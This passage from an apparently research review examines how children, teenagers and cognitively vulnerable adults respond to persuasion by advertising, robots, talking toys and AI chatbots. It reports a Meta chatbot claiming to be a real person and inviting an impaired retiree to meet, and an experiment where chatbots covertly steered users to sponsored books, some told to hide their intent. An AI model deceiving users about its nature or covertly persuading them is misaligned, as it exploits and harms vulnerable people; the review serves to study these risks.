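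That last result is odd, and it may not mean much because it depends on the same yes-or-no questions. But Hoek and colleagues report that most studies of this kind have found children responding *more* favourably to a brand when they are more aware of what the advertising is for. They suggest that children's realizing a message is supposed to make them like something may itself persuade them to like it.

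*Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities* (Packer, Croker and colleagues, 2022) is the largest recent synthesis, covering 38 articles on people aged 6 to 17. In the nine studies similar enough to combine, advertising for unhealthy products made attitudes towards the brand or product more favourable by about 0.4 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average child who saw the advertising liked the product more than about 65% of the children who hadn't. Results varied widely between studies, but the overall conclusion was that understanding advertising better did not protect young people from its influence.

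Some studies, however, suggest that persuasion knowledge can help children resist persuasion. In a Belgian experiment in the review, children aged 11 to 14 who lacked this knowledge came to like a brand of ice lolly more than those who had it. *When persuasive intent and product's healthiness make a difference for young consumers* reports that children aged 7 to 13 had less favourable food preferences when they grasped an advertisement's persuasive intent. Knowledge seems to help some children some of the time, but not reliably enough to assume that a well-informed ten-year-old is safe.

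One likely reason is that children rarely stop to think about advertising. Rozendaal, Lapierre and colleagues (2011), in *Reconsidering advertising literacy as a defense against advertising effects*, argue that modern advertising works mainly through feelings and that children process it with little effort or scrutiny. Using knowledge as a defence also requires executive function and emotion regulation (managing one's own emotional reactions), which are both immature in children. They therefore propose measuring whether children use what they know and whether they generally dislike or distrust advertising. Such distrust takes little effort, so it might protect a child who isn't thinking hard.

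Moses describes how each part of executive function could fail. A child may be unable to ignore an appealing sound or picture, or to turn her attention from it to something duller, such as the price. She may lose track of what she knows when a lot is happening at once. Or she may understand everything and buy the product anyway. In a study he cites of an online game built around a food brand, children recognized the persuasive intent, disbelieved the claims and still preferred the brand.

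Lapierre (2013), in *Development and Persuasion Processing*, measured these abilities in 79 children aged 6 to 9. He tested theory of mind with stories about false beliefs, including what one character thinks another thinks. He tested executive function with a memory test and computer tasks that required the children to hold back a response or ignore a distraction. Their parents filled in questionnaires on self-control, emotions and arguments over shopping. The children also watched an episode of *SpongeBob SquarePants* with commercials for one of two cereals, and had bowls of both to eat from.

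Children who did better on the false-belief stories understood selling intent better, and once Lapierre accounted for those scores, age and language ability no longer predicted that understanding. This supports the view that theory of mind matters more than age itself. But the scores did not predict understanding of persuasive intent, which is harder to grasp and which theory of mind should explain best.

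Children with weaker executive function asked their parents for more products. So did children who had trouble controlling their excitement, and they also argued more with their parents about it. Lapierre advises caution because he tested so many relationships that some could have appeared by chance. The cereal experiment can't settle whether self-control helps children resist persuasion, because the commercials hardly changed what the children ate or chose. A separate study, Hoek et al. (2020), concludes that inhibitory control plays an important role in countering advertising effects. These results fit the idea that self-control protects children when knowledge does not, but they are too limited to support a firm claim.

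### Teenagers and neurodivergent children

Teenagers generally know more about advertising than younger children do, but the improvement with age is uneven. Packer and colleagues found eight studies in which understanding increased with age, four that showed no significant difference between age groups and one that showed a decrease. Most of these studies included no one older than 12. In the study that showed a decrease, Dutch pupils watched a YouTube video sponsored by the soft drink brand Fanta. When the video had no sponsorship label, pupils aged 12 to 14 recognized the advertising more often than those aged 15 and 16. The age groups did not differ in their understanding of its persuasive intent.

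Advertising still influences teenagers. In an American experiment with 3,665 people aged 13 to 17, those who watched four television commercials for e-cigarettes had more positive attitudes towards them than those who watched none. Packer and colleagues note that sensitivity to rewards changes from early adolescence while self-control is still developing, and that teenagers are especially open to influence from people their own age. All three factors could make teenagers more susceptible to an engaging companion that acts like a friend, although none of these studies included one.

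Researchers know much less about neurodivergent children, such as autistic children and those with attention disorders. The FTC staff paper notes that about 15% of American children, some 7.2 million, receive special education, and that much of the research leaves them out. These children often develop at different ages and rates, so the FTC staff doubt that the usual ages apply to them. The APA task force had also noted that many children with developmental disabilities find it harder to recognize other people's perspectives, and inferred that they are at a particular disadvantage with advertising.

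That inference is reasonable for some of these children but not all. A child with an attention disorder may understand what a commercial is for but have trouble acting on that knowledge, while another child may have good self-control but miss what the advertiser wants. A single age limit would suit neither well. Lapierre's study also suggests a problem with measuring these differences. Parents' answers to a questionnaire that clinicians use in diagnosing attention disorders mostly didn't match the children's results on the tests of executive function.

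### What advertising labels do for children

If children under 12 can use what they know only when prompted, a disclosure (a label or message telling viewers that something is an advertisement) might prompt them. It can work only if the child notices and understands it, and many children don't understand the usual wording. The APA task force cites research in which fewer than a quarter of children from kindergarten to second grade (roughly ages 5 to 8) understood "some assembly required" in a toy commercial. Changing the wording to "you have to put it together" more than doubled that share.

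Google reported something similar about YouTube at an FTC workshop. Only one child in ten understood the phrase "includes paid promotion", and the youngest could not read it. Google then tried an icon linked to an animated video, with text explaining that the channel "got money or free things" to make the sponsored video. Nine in ten children could then say that a company had given the creator something and hoped children would buy something. This is a big improvement, but the children had watched a lesson as well as read a plainer label. Explaining sponsorship just after a lesson is also easier than remembering it halfway through a favourite video.

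Children may understand a disclosure label and still be unaffected by it. Hoek and colleagues showed children aged 7 to 16 a vlogger's sponsored video, and gave some of them a disclosure beforehand. The researchers expected the disclosure to remind children of what they knew about advertising, which could then lead to reactance, the irritation and resistance people feel when someone pushes them. But the children who saw the disclosure showed no more awareness of persuasion than those who didn't. This may be because the brand was so prominent in the video that the children didn't need to be told. Earlier studies of films and television programmes had found that disclosures can help.

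Children who were more critical of the advertising in the vlog also liked the brand less, which fits the suggestion that distrust protects children better than knowledge does. But this relationship appeared only when children reported their attitudes on a questionnaire, not when the researchers used an indirect task that did not require them to reflect on the video. Some children may have worked out their criticisms while answering the questions.

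The wording of a label can matter even for teenagers. In the Fanta study (van Reijmersdal and van Dam, 2020), one disclosure stated that the influencer "is paid to promote" the product, and another added the purpose, "to make you like" it. According to the FTC staff paper, 12- to 14-year-olds who saw the shorter version were significantly less likely to recognize the advertising and understand its persuasive intent. Children of that age presumably know that companies pay people in order to sell things, yet they did better when the label stated the connection. A notice that a companion is a machine gives even less information than the shorter Fanta label, because it mentions neither the company nor what the company has to gain.

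## How do children respond when a machine tries to influence them?

Unlike commercials, robots and talking toys can respond to what a child says. In most experiments on how children react to these machines, a child spends a few minutes with one while it follows a script or a researcher controls it remotely. A few experiments tested whether the machine could change what children said or did, which is the closest any of them came to testing persuasion. Others measured whether children believed what the machine told them or how they felt about it, but a child who likes and believes a robot may still refuse to do what it asks.

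### Three robots and an easy question

The best-known experiment copies one that the psychologist Solomon Asch published in 1951. Asch asked people which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but actors posing as participants answered first, and on two thirds of the trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The real participants went along with them on 32% of those trials.

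Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, replaced the actors with three humanoid Nao robots, each 58 cm tall. The robots sat at the table with the participant, blinked, moved their hands and answered in different voices. After answering, a robot sometimes looked at the participant for a second and a half, which the researchers intended as mild social pressure. The robots answered wrongly on 12 of the 18 trials.

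In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 60 adults to do the test alone, with three human actors or with the robots, with 20 adults in each group. Adults who sat with the actors became much less accurate, and 83% of their wrong answers matched the actors' answers. The robots had no detectable effect on adults.

In the second experiment, 43 children aged 7 to 9 took the test at a primary school, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. According to the University of Plymouth, the children who took it alone scored 87%, while those with the robots scored 75%. When the robots were wrong, 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots' answers. Each trial had two wrong lines to choose from, so careless mistakes would have matched only about half the time.

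The children still answered correctly three times out of four. If 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots', they gave the robots' answer on only about 19% of the trials, and some of those answers were probably ordinary mistakes.

The children were no less accurate on the six trials when the robots were right, so the robots weren't simply distracting them. The children may have been deferring to the adult who ran the test and treated the robots as fellow participants. Vollmer and colleagues accept that possibility, but point out that a robot will usually belong to someone and may carry that person's authority. That seems likely with a toy that a parent has bought.

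The study did not test children with human peers, because it is hard to get several children to act convincingly. It therefore can't show whether the children were especially open to robots or just follow any group more than adults do. The children also had only one session, so it is unknown whether the robots' influence would have grown or worn off.

The line-judging task differs from life with a companion in ways that could make a companion's influence stronger or weaker. Asch found that people conformed more when the lines were harder to tell apart, so children might rely more on a robot's opinion about something they can't check, such as which toy is best. But he found that people conformed much less when even one member of the group disagreed with the rest, and that those who wrote their answers privately tended to resist. A child alone with one companion faces no unanimous group, and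 so might conform less. Vollmer and colleagues ask whether robots that recommend products would get more compliance than traditional advertising does, but their robots recommended nothing and gave no reasons for their answers.

### Bad advice from a doll

*My Doll Says It's OK* (Williams, Breazeal and colleagues, 2018) came closer to testing persuasion, because its doll urged children to break a rule. The researchers used My Friend Cayla, a commercial talking doll that looks and sounds like a toddler, and controlled its speech from a phone. Forty children aged 4 to 10 watched five videos and said whether the behaviour in each was "OK or not OK". Two videos were about moral wrongs (teasing and hitting another child) and three were about conventions, such as not taking out a toy during snack time. Next, 12 of the children played noughts and crosses with the doll, 14 played with an adult, and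 14 had no partner. All the children then answered the questions again. Where there was a partner, the doll or adult answered first and always said that the behaviour was OK.

Children who heard the adult were more likely than those with no partner to change their answers about conventions, but the difference on moral questions was too small to be reliable. The doll produced the opposite pattern, with more children changing their minds about teasing and hitting. The evidence for this alarming result is weak, because only 12 children heard the doll and neither of its statistically significant effects would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Some children may also have been experimenting with the doll. One stared at it and disagreed with its first answer, then agreed with it on the next three questions.

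Afterwards, 31 of the children took a harder test. A researcher gave each child a box with a treat in it, asked the child not to look inside, and left the room for up to five minutes. Once a minute, the doll or the adult encouraged the child to look, at first by wondering aloud what was in the box and finally by telling the child to open it. Six of the 12 children with the adult opened the box, compared with two of the other 19. Those with the doll waited 4 minutes and 58 seconds on average, slightly longer than children with no one tempting them.

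Most of the children told the doll no, and some scolded it. "No Cayla, you're being very naughty," said one, moving the box out of its reach. Williams and colleagues suggest that these children saw Cayla as a younger child who had yet to learn the rules. They expect a toy would have more influence if it had an adult's voice or if the child had known it longer. They attribute the adult's success mostly to rapport, though children may also have assumed an adult could give them permission.

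The children's opinions of the doll did not predict whether they followed it. One boy rejected all its answers and repeatedly scolded it, then told the researchers that it always told the truth because it was "a very nice doll". Surveys of children's trust in a machine may therefore reveal little about how they would respond to its requests.

### Favours for a robot, and concern for its feelings

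Children readily do small favours for a robot. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues introduced 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 to Robovie, a humanoid robot that the researchers secretly controlled. On the way across the laboratory, Robovie asked each child to move a ball blocking its path, and every child did. Later it asked for a hug, and 94% agreed. These favours required almost nothing of the children, and the study did not compare Robovie with a person making the same requests. Williams and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a slightly more demanding request. Children were as likely to tell a pretend secret to a robot as to an adult, after a similar amount of prompting.

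Robovie's session ended with a staged scene in which a second experimenter interrupted its guessing game with the child and told it to go into the closet. Robovie protested that this was unfair and that her remarks hurt its feelings. "I'm scared of being in the closet," it said as she led it away. Researchers then interviewed each child for about 50 minutes.

| Children's answers about Robovie | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
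|---|---|---|---|
| It has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| It can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| I would need to comfort it if it told me it was sad | 83% | 93% | 67% |
| It was wrong to put it in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |

In these studies, the question about comfort comes closest to testing a plea like Miko 3's. Two thirds of the 15-year-olds said they would need to comfort a sad robot, although fewer than half thought it had feelings. The question was hypothetical, so it can't show how many of them would have stayed longer to cheer Robovie up. In the laboratory, few children spoke up as the experimenter led Robovie away, although 88% later agreed with the robot that stopping its turn had been unfair. Most also thought that a person could own or sell Robovie.

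Kahn and colleagues also asked the children whether someone at a nearby computer was controlling the robot, presenting the idea as another child's. The idea was correct, but 81% of the children rejected it, with no difference between the age groups. In terms of Friestad and Wright's model, these children had identified the wrong agent, the robot instead of the people running it.

Concern for robots seems to decline further by adulthood. *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* reports three experiments with 415 children and one with 156 adults. The children generally thought that robots had mental lives and moral standing. Older children were less likely to think that robots could feel things, and the adults overwhelmingly denied it. These findings, like most of Kahn and colleagues', are about attachment and moral regard. They make it plausible that a robot could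 exploit a child's sympathy, but researchers did not test this in either study.

### When the machine has been wrong

In some experiments, children were more careful than these results suggest. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024), 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults played an online word game. On each of eight turns, the player saw a strange object and chose its name from three made-up words. A partner, either a Nao robot or a woman, suggested an answer first. The partner was right on the first four turns and wrong on the last four, and the player learned the correct answer after every turn.

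At the start, about 60% of children chose the word their partner suggested, whether the partner was the robot or the woman. Random guessing would have produced about 33%. Trust rose as the partner kept being right, and most children still followed its advice after its first mistake. After the second mistake, no more than 43% followed it in any version of the game. Adults lost trust more slowly, and between 39% and 64% of them still followed the advice at that point.

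Trust fell by 45 percentage points between the accurate and inaccurate parts of the game among 6- and 7-year-olds and by 33 points among adults, while 4- and 5-year-olds did not differ reliably from either group. The difference between the older children and the adults is small and was no larger for the robot than for the woman, so it shows more about how people treat unreliable partners than about robots. Part of it may come from the procedure, since an experimenter on a video call told the children whenever their partner was wrong, while the adults played unsupervised.

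The partner also responded to its own mistakes in different ways. It either admitted the mistake, admitted it and apologized, or pointed and said, "ha ha I told you the wrong one." Children lost trust fastest in the partner that taunted them, and many explained that it had meant to mislead them. Adults also recognized the bad intention, but this did not make them significantly less likely to follow the advice. So even young children can recognize a hostile motive and act on it, at least when the robot shows it openly.

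Six- and 7-year-olds trusted an apologetic robot more than an apologetic woman. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children this age may take a person's apology as mere good manners but a robot's as sincere. If so, a chatbot that apologizes whenever it makes a mistake could keep children's trust for longer than its accuracy justifies.

Studies of preschoolers mostly agree that an informant's accuracy affects children's trust, but they disagree on whether young children prefer people or robots. In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more ...*, Li and Yow (2024) tested 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5 and found that they trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate person. The older children distrusted the robot and the person about equally when either had been wrong, while the younger ones were more forgiving of the person. But in *Young children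 are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, Dolan (2024) reports a study in which children aged 3 to 6 tended to favour a robot over a human when the two gave conflicting information.

### Why the results differ

Age can't explain the main contradiction. The oldest children in Flanagan and colleagues' game were about as old as the youngest in the line test. If scepticism simply grew with age, the 7- to 9-year-olds in the line test should have ignored the robots. The adults' behaviour is equally puzzling, since they resisted the robots but stuck with an unreliable partner in the word game.

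The two tasks give people different reasons to agree with a robot. People who don't know an answer may take someone else's as information, which psychologists call informational conformity. The word game tested this, since nobody could know which made-up word was correct. The line test was designed to measure normative conformity, in which people can see the right answer but give the wrong one to fit in. An adult could sensibly rely on a partner that had usually been right without wanting acceptance from three small robots. A child might quickly stop using a robot's information but find it awkward to contradict three of them out loud.

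Children also learned about the robots' errors in different ways. In the word game, a buzzer sounded and the experimenter confirmed that the partner was wrong, and a child who kept agreeing with it kept losing. In the line test, the children had to rely on what they saw, and they lost nothing by agreeing. A plea for company is more like the line test, because when a toy says it would miss the child, no signal follows to show whether that is wrong. A child who is good at rejecting inaccurate information may therefore get no chance to use that skill.

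*Technological and interpersonal trust in child-robot interaction*, an exploratory study, found that children distinguished between trusting a robot as technology and trusting it as they would a person. Some gave its technical properties as a reason for trusting it personally. A child might reason that a robot can keep a secret because it does only what it is programmed to do. If a robot gets the name of an object wrong, children should trust it less as technology, but they could still see it as a friend.

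It is less clear whether children trust a robot more if they think it has a mind. The magazine The Psychologist describes research in which young children's trust in what a robot told them seemed to depend on how much of a mind they thought it had. But in a study by Flanagan and colleagues, children who thought the robot knew a lot of answers trusted it more, while those who thought it could think or tell good from bad did not.

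Closeness might matter more than any of these factors, but these experiments can't show how much, because the children had only just met the machines. The MIT robot Tega spent months with some children, but the researchers measured engagement and learning and did not test whether the children would break a rule for it. The children who scolded Cayla had known it for only one game of noughts and crosses, and might have answered differently after six months of bedtime conversations.

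### Telling children that a robot has no feelings

Adults could try to weaken a robot's emotional influence by explaining what it is, but several early attempts had little effect. Children in those studies still felt companionship towards a robot after controlling it themselves, or thought it had free will after watching someone program it. Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities*, suspected that these explanations had covered the wrong subject. Children can believe that a robot is a machine and also that it has feelings, so explaining the machinery may not change their belief that it has feelings.

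In one study, 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9 spent about 12 minutes with a Nao robot, which chatted, told a story, danced and mimed sports for them to guess. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. She told half the children that the robot lacked some human ability, such as having feelings or understanding other people. She told the other half unrelated facts of about the same length, for example that fairy tales often have dragons in them.

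On a five-point scale, the explanations reduced children's ratings of how humanlike the robot was from 3.5 to 1.6. The questionnaire items closely resembled what the experimenter had just said, so some children may have been repeating the lesson, but a second questionnaire also showed a large drop. Trust, meaning belief in the robot's honesty and good intentions, fell from 4.3 to 3.9. Closeness went from 3.9 to 3.8, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so the children who had learned that the robot had no feelings liked it about as much as the others did.

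In later experiments, the robot did some of the explaining itself. In *Transparent robots (2023)*, a robot told children that it was a machine and lacked certain human abilities, and both their trust in it and their closeness to it fell. Van Straten, Peter and Kühne tested two other kinds of openness: telling children that a person was operating the robot, and having the robot describe itself. Each was tried with some of the children, and neither changed trust or closeness.

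| Form of disclosure | Children | Effect on trust | Effect on closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter explains that the robot lacks human mental abilities | 144, aged 8–9 | Lower | None detected |
| Robot explains that it is a machine and lacks these abilities | 276, aged 8–10 | Lower | Lower |
| Researchers reveal the remote control, or the robot describes itself | 168, aged 7–10 | None detected | None detected |

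The results suggest that disclosure can work if it is explicit about the robot's lack of a mind, though it is unclear whether it also reduces attachment. All three experiments measured feelings and beliefs about the robot, but did not test whether an informed child would find it easier to refuse a request. The conditions in the 2020 experiment were also unusually favourable. An adult sat beside the child and corrected the impression 14 times in 12 minutes, and the robot never claimed to have feelings. A companion that says it will be sad contradicts the adult's explanation, and it can do so every day when no adult is present.

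### Toys and chatbots built on language models

Cayla and the robots in these experiments could say much less than today's toys. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) observed eight children aged 6 to 11 with three toys made by Curio that use language models to hold open-ended conversations. The children were curious about the toys and questioned them as they might a new acquaintance, trying to work out whether each was more like a friend or an authority figure. But the conversations often broke down, and the toys did not behave as their apparent intelligence had led the children to expect. The children responded by testing and provoking the toys, and their play became increasingly adversarial.

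This fits with the children who scolded Cayla, and suggests that a toy's clumsiness gives children some protection. If so, the protection may shrink as the technology improves. These eight children were also unusually well placed to be critical, because they belonged to a group that regularly helps researchers design technology and they met the toys together, with adults they knew. A child alone with a toy would have no one to join in teasing it. The study is about how children make sense of AI toys and does not measure whether a toy can persuade them.

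Children also test chatbots, though more politely. In *Ask Me Anything*, Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025) let 63 pupils, most of them about 7 or between 12 and 14, question a chatbot about astronomy, dinosaurs or sneakers for up to ten minutes. The pupils generally trusted it and called it "smart" and "knowledgeable". Some of the older ones first checked it with questions they could already answer, such as how big a T. rex was or what a pair of Jordans cost. Such questions are a sensible way to check a chatbot's accuracy, but they don't reveal whether it was designed to keep a child talking.

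Older and younger children may have different ideas of what makes a chatbot trustworthy. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 students aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. Those aged 14 to 18 associated trustworthiness with a chatbot being open about its limits and showing confidence that matched its reliability. Those aged 10 to 13 made their chatbots sound more confident, and tended to call a chatbot trustworthy if it did what its maker intended. Some deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers, and considered them trustworthy because they worked as intended.

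The comparison involved only 24 younger and 15 older students, and it concerns trust, not persuasion. The younger students' definition makes some sense for people judging chatbots they have built themselves, because they know what the chatbot is for. A child using a commercial companion did not choose its purpose and would need to know what the company wants from it before applying the same definition.

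## Which adults also fail to recognize persuasion by a machine?

Most adults know that a company selling a product wants something from them, but that knowledge helps only if they can use it while talking to the chatbot. Dementia, brain injury and some intellectual disabilities can permanently limit a person's ability to doubt a claim or work out a speaker's motives. Psychosis or acute distress can temporarily do the same to someone who is usually hard to fool. A company can also hide the persuasion so well that few people of any age or ability would notice it.

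### Thongbue Wongbandue and "Big sis Billie"

In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey known as Bue, packed a suitcase to visit a woman in New York who was actually a Meta chatbot. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, a Reuters investigation (Horwitz, 2025), draws on interviews with his family and the transcript of his chats. Bue had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the concentration he needed to cook. He had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and his wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

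Bue met the chatbot, a character Meta had created called "Big sis Billie", on Facebook Messenger. His first message was the letter "T", apparently a typo. According to his daughter, every reply after that was "incredibly flirty". He told the chatbot that he'd had a stroke and was confused. It wrote of feelings "beyond just sisterly love" and proposed meeting in person. When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him a street address and a door code.

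His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip. His wife hid his phone, and his son called the police, who said they could not stop him from leaving. Bue fell in the dark while hurrying to catch a train and injured his head and neck. He died after three days on life support.

Meta had disclosed that Billie was a machine. A notice at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, and "AI" appeared in small type under the character's name. But the chatbot's first few messages pushed the notice off the screen, and a blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared beside its picture. Bue also had doubts and asked whether Billie was real. He might have been able to act on a truthful answer, which his daughter thought would probably have deterred him.

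His wife suspected that somebody was manipulating him, but she thought it was a robber luring him into the city. In Friestad and Wright's model, she had persuasion knowledge but identified the wrong agent. Their daughter recognized the friend as an AI only after the accident, when the family opened his messages.

A single case can't show how often this happens, and it is unclear whether engagement training produced the flirting. Horwitz reports that Meta's internal guidelines did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing meetings. Current and former employees told him the guidelines reflected the company's emphasis on engagement. Meta declined to comment on Bue's death. Four months after he died, a Reuters reporter found that Billie was still inviting users on dates.

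### How brain injury and dementia affect doubt

People can lose some of their ability to doubt while keeping most of their other mental abilities. *A Neuropsychological Test of Belief and Doubt* (Asp, Manzel and colleagues, 2012) compared 18 people who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, with 21 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 10 healthy adults. All read print advertisements based on ones that the US Federal Trade Commission had ruled misleading. One advertised luggage of "American Quality" that came from a factory in Mexico.

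The participants then rated their belief in the misleading claim on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant full belief. The average was 3.9 for people with prefrontal damage, 5.3 for those with other brain damage and 5.1 for the healthy adults. The prefrontal group was the most inclined to buy the products, even though its average IQ was 108 and its memory scores were similar to those of the other patients.

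Three of the six advertisements ended with a disclaimer that contradicted the claim. In one, the claim was pain relief without the side effects of ordinary painkillers, and the disclaimer was that the product could cause nausea. The prefrontal group was still the most credulous. Asp and colleagues think that people automatically believe a statement when they understand it, and need the prefrontal cortex to mark it as false afterwards. The study is too small to establish that theory, but its result resembles a difficulty children have with advertising, where they may understand a warning without using it.

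Dementia does not affect everyone in this way. The review *Exploring the Relationship Between Deficits in Social Cognition and Neurodegenerative Dementia* cites several studies in which people with early Alzheimer's disease were as good as healthy people at working out what others think, although they got worse as the disease progressed. Frontotemporal dementia, which mainly damages the front and sides of the brain, tends to impair this ability more. In *Studying Social Cognition in Patients with Schizophrenia and Patients with Frontotemporal Dementia*, Kosmidis, Aretouli and colleagues (2008) showed patients videos of people being sincere, sarcastic or deceitful. Those with frontotemporal dementia did badly when they had to rely on cues like tone of voice, but they could recognize sarcasm when the words gave extra clues. Some of them might therefore understand a plain statement of what a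 chatbot is and who profits from it, even if they would miss a hint.

Research on fraud gives good reason not to treat every older person as incapable. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, researchers simulated a scam by posing as a fictitious government agency and contacting older people about their retirement benefits. Of those contacted, 68.5% did not engage, 15.1% engaged but stayed wary, and 16.4% engaged without scepticism. Nearly three quarters of the last group provided personal information. Those who did made up about 12% of everyone contacted, which is a small minority but still a lot of potential victims.

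Cognitive ability partly predicts which adults are susceptible to fraud. A study in the review *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults* found a correlation of −0.30 between overall cognition and susceptibility, so cognition accounted for about 9% of the variation. Judges, Gallant and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization*, surveyed 151 people aged 60 to 90 and found no demographic differences between fraud victims and non-victims, although victims reported lower cognitive ability.

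A diagnosis alone is a crude measure of who needs protection. *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* reports that among 50 older people with cognitive decline, those with better general cognitive function scored as *more* vulnerable to scams. Perhaps people who function fairly well still answer their own phones and manage their own money, so they have more chances to make a mistake.

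### Companion robots in dementia care

Most research on machine companions for people with dementia concerns robot pets. For *Robotic misinformation in dementia care* (2024), Persson, Thunman and colleagues spent about 100 hours in five Swedish care homes that used robot cats and dogs. Some residents treated the robots as living animals, some as objects and some as something in between. One resident, Elisabeth, looked at a robot cat in astonishment and asked whether it was alive, then whether it would pee indoors. The care worker assured her that "he" would not, which was true but didn't tell her that the cat was a robot.

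Care workers often responded to a resident's feelings in this way instead of explaining the robot. According to *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*, care staff and managers emphasized residents' wellbeing more than the worry that robots deceive them. Persson and colleagues' findings give this approach some support, since some residents enjoyed a robot they knew was fake, while others were afraid of one they took to be real. However, the scoping review *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia* recommends that carers introduce the pets as robots, because some people with dementia have mistaken them for real animals.

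Many people say in advance that they would not want such a deception. In *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked 825 American adults to imagine having dementia and being allowed to believe that a talking companion was human. Of those who answered, 69% said they would be uncomfortable with this, including 73% of people aged 65 and over and 64% of younger adults. The sample was overwhelmingly white and well educated, and people may feel differently once they have dementia. An older participant in *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* also objected to a robot speaking in a relative's voice: "That would deceive me, I don't want that."

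These studies are about deception and comfort more than persuasion, since a purring robot cat doesn't ask its owner to do anything. A resident who thinks the cat is alive might be more willing to do what a talking version asked, but the studies did not test this. They also provide little evidence about people with intellectual disabilities, because Asp and colleagues excluded them and the research on scams and robot pets is about older adults.

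### Psychosis and acute distress

The evidence on temporary limits is even more indirect. In the video study by Kosmidis and colleagues, people with schizophrenia understood sincere remarks normally but had trouble recognizing sarcasm and lies. Someone with this difficulty could follow everything a companion said and still miss that its declaration of love was untrue. But schizophrenia is a long-term condition, and the study, which did not involve chatbots, does not show how people's understanding changes during an acute episode.

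Distress probably matters because recognizing a motive takes attention, as Campbell and Kirmani's work on salespeople suggests. Someone who writes to a companion at three in the morning after a breakup is unlikely to be thinking about the company's subscription revenue. A month later, the same person might recognize the same message as persuasion. An age check at sign-up can't detect this kind of change, and the user may have no diagnosis that would alert anyone.

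### When the persuasion is hidden from everyone

Healthy, well-informed adults can also miss persuasion. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 American adults who regularly read ebooks. About 61% had at least a bachelor's degree, and three quarters used an AI assistant at least a few times a week. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real ebooks and chose one to receive. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books shown to each participant as "sponsored", without telling most participants.

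Some participants used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one version the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other versions it had instructions to persuade people to pick the sponsored ones.

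| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

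Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. With the ordinary persuasive chatbot, 22.3% of participants noticed bias, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored, so average accuracy was 17.9%. The score was low mainly because most participants didn't notice the persuasion. Those who did could usually tell what the chatbot was promoting.

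People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, and people using the search engine did not pick one significantly more often. Switching from search to a neutral chatbot made little difference. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the rate by another 34 percentage points, which suggests that the instructions changed the choice of about one person in three.

The chatbot promoted sponsored books partly by making the others sound worse. It wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than an unsponsored one, and often added caveats to its descriptions of the unsponsored books. Conversations with more of these one-sided caveats were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, although the researchers did not vary the tactics experimentally. A reader would have trouble spotting this slant without knowing how else the chatbot could have described the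 same books.

When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, it became harder to detect but less persuasive. Even so, 40.7% of people chose a sponsored book, well above the share who did so with the neutral chatbot.

Participants in the labelled group knew from the start that the chatbot would promote certain books, and each of those books carried a "Sponsored" label, yet 55.5% chose one. That was 5.7 points lower than in the unlabelled version, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 15-point reduction to a slight increase. The comparison is also between two experiments run about two weeks apart. The labels may have reduced the chatbot's influence somewhat, but they came nowhere near eliminating it. Despite the warning, three fifths of this group reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels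 but did not connect them with the way the chatbot was arguing.

The stakes were low, which may have made people easier to steer. Most participants swapped their book for one dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept their book, with no reliable difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this similarity to mean that the persuasive chatbot produced real conviction. It could equally mean that few people in any group cared much about their choice. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the groups with a persuasive chatbot.

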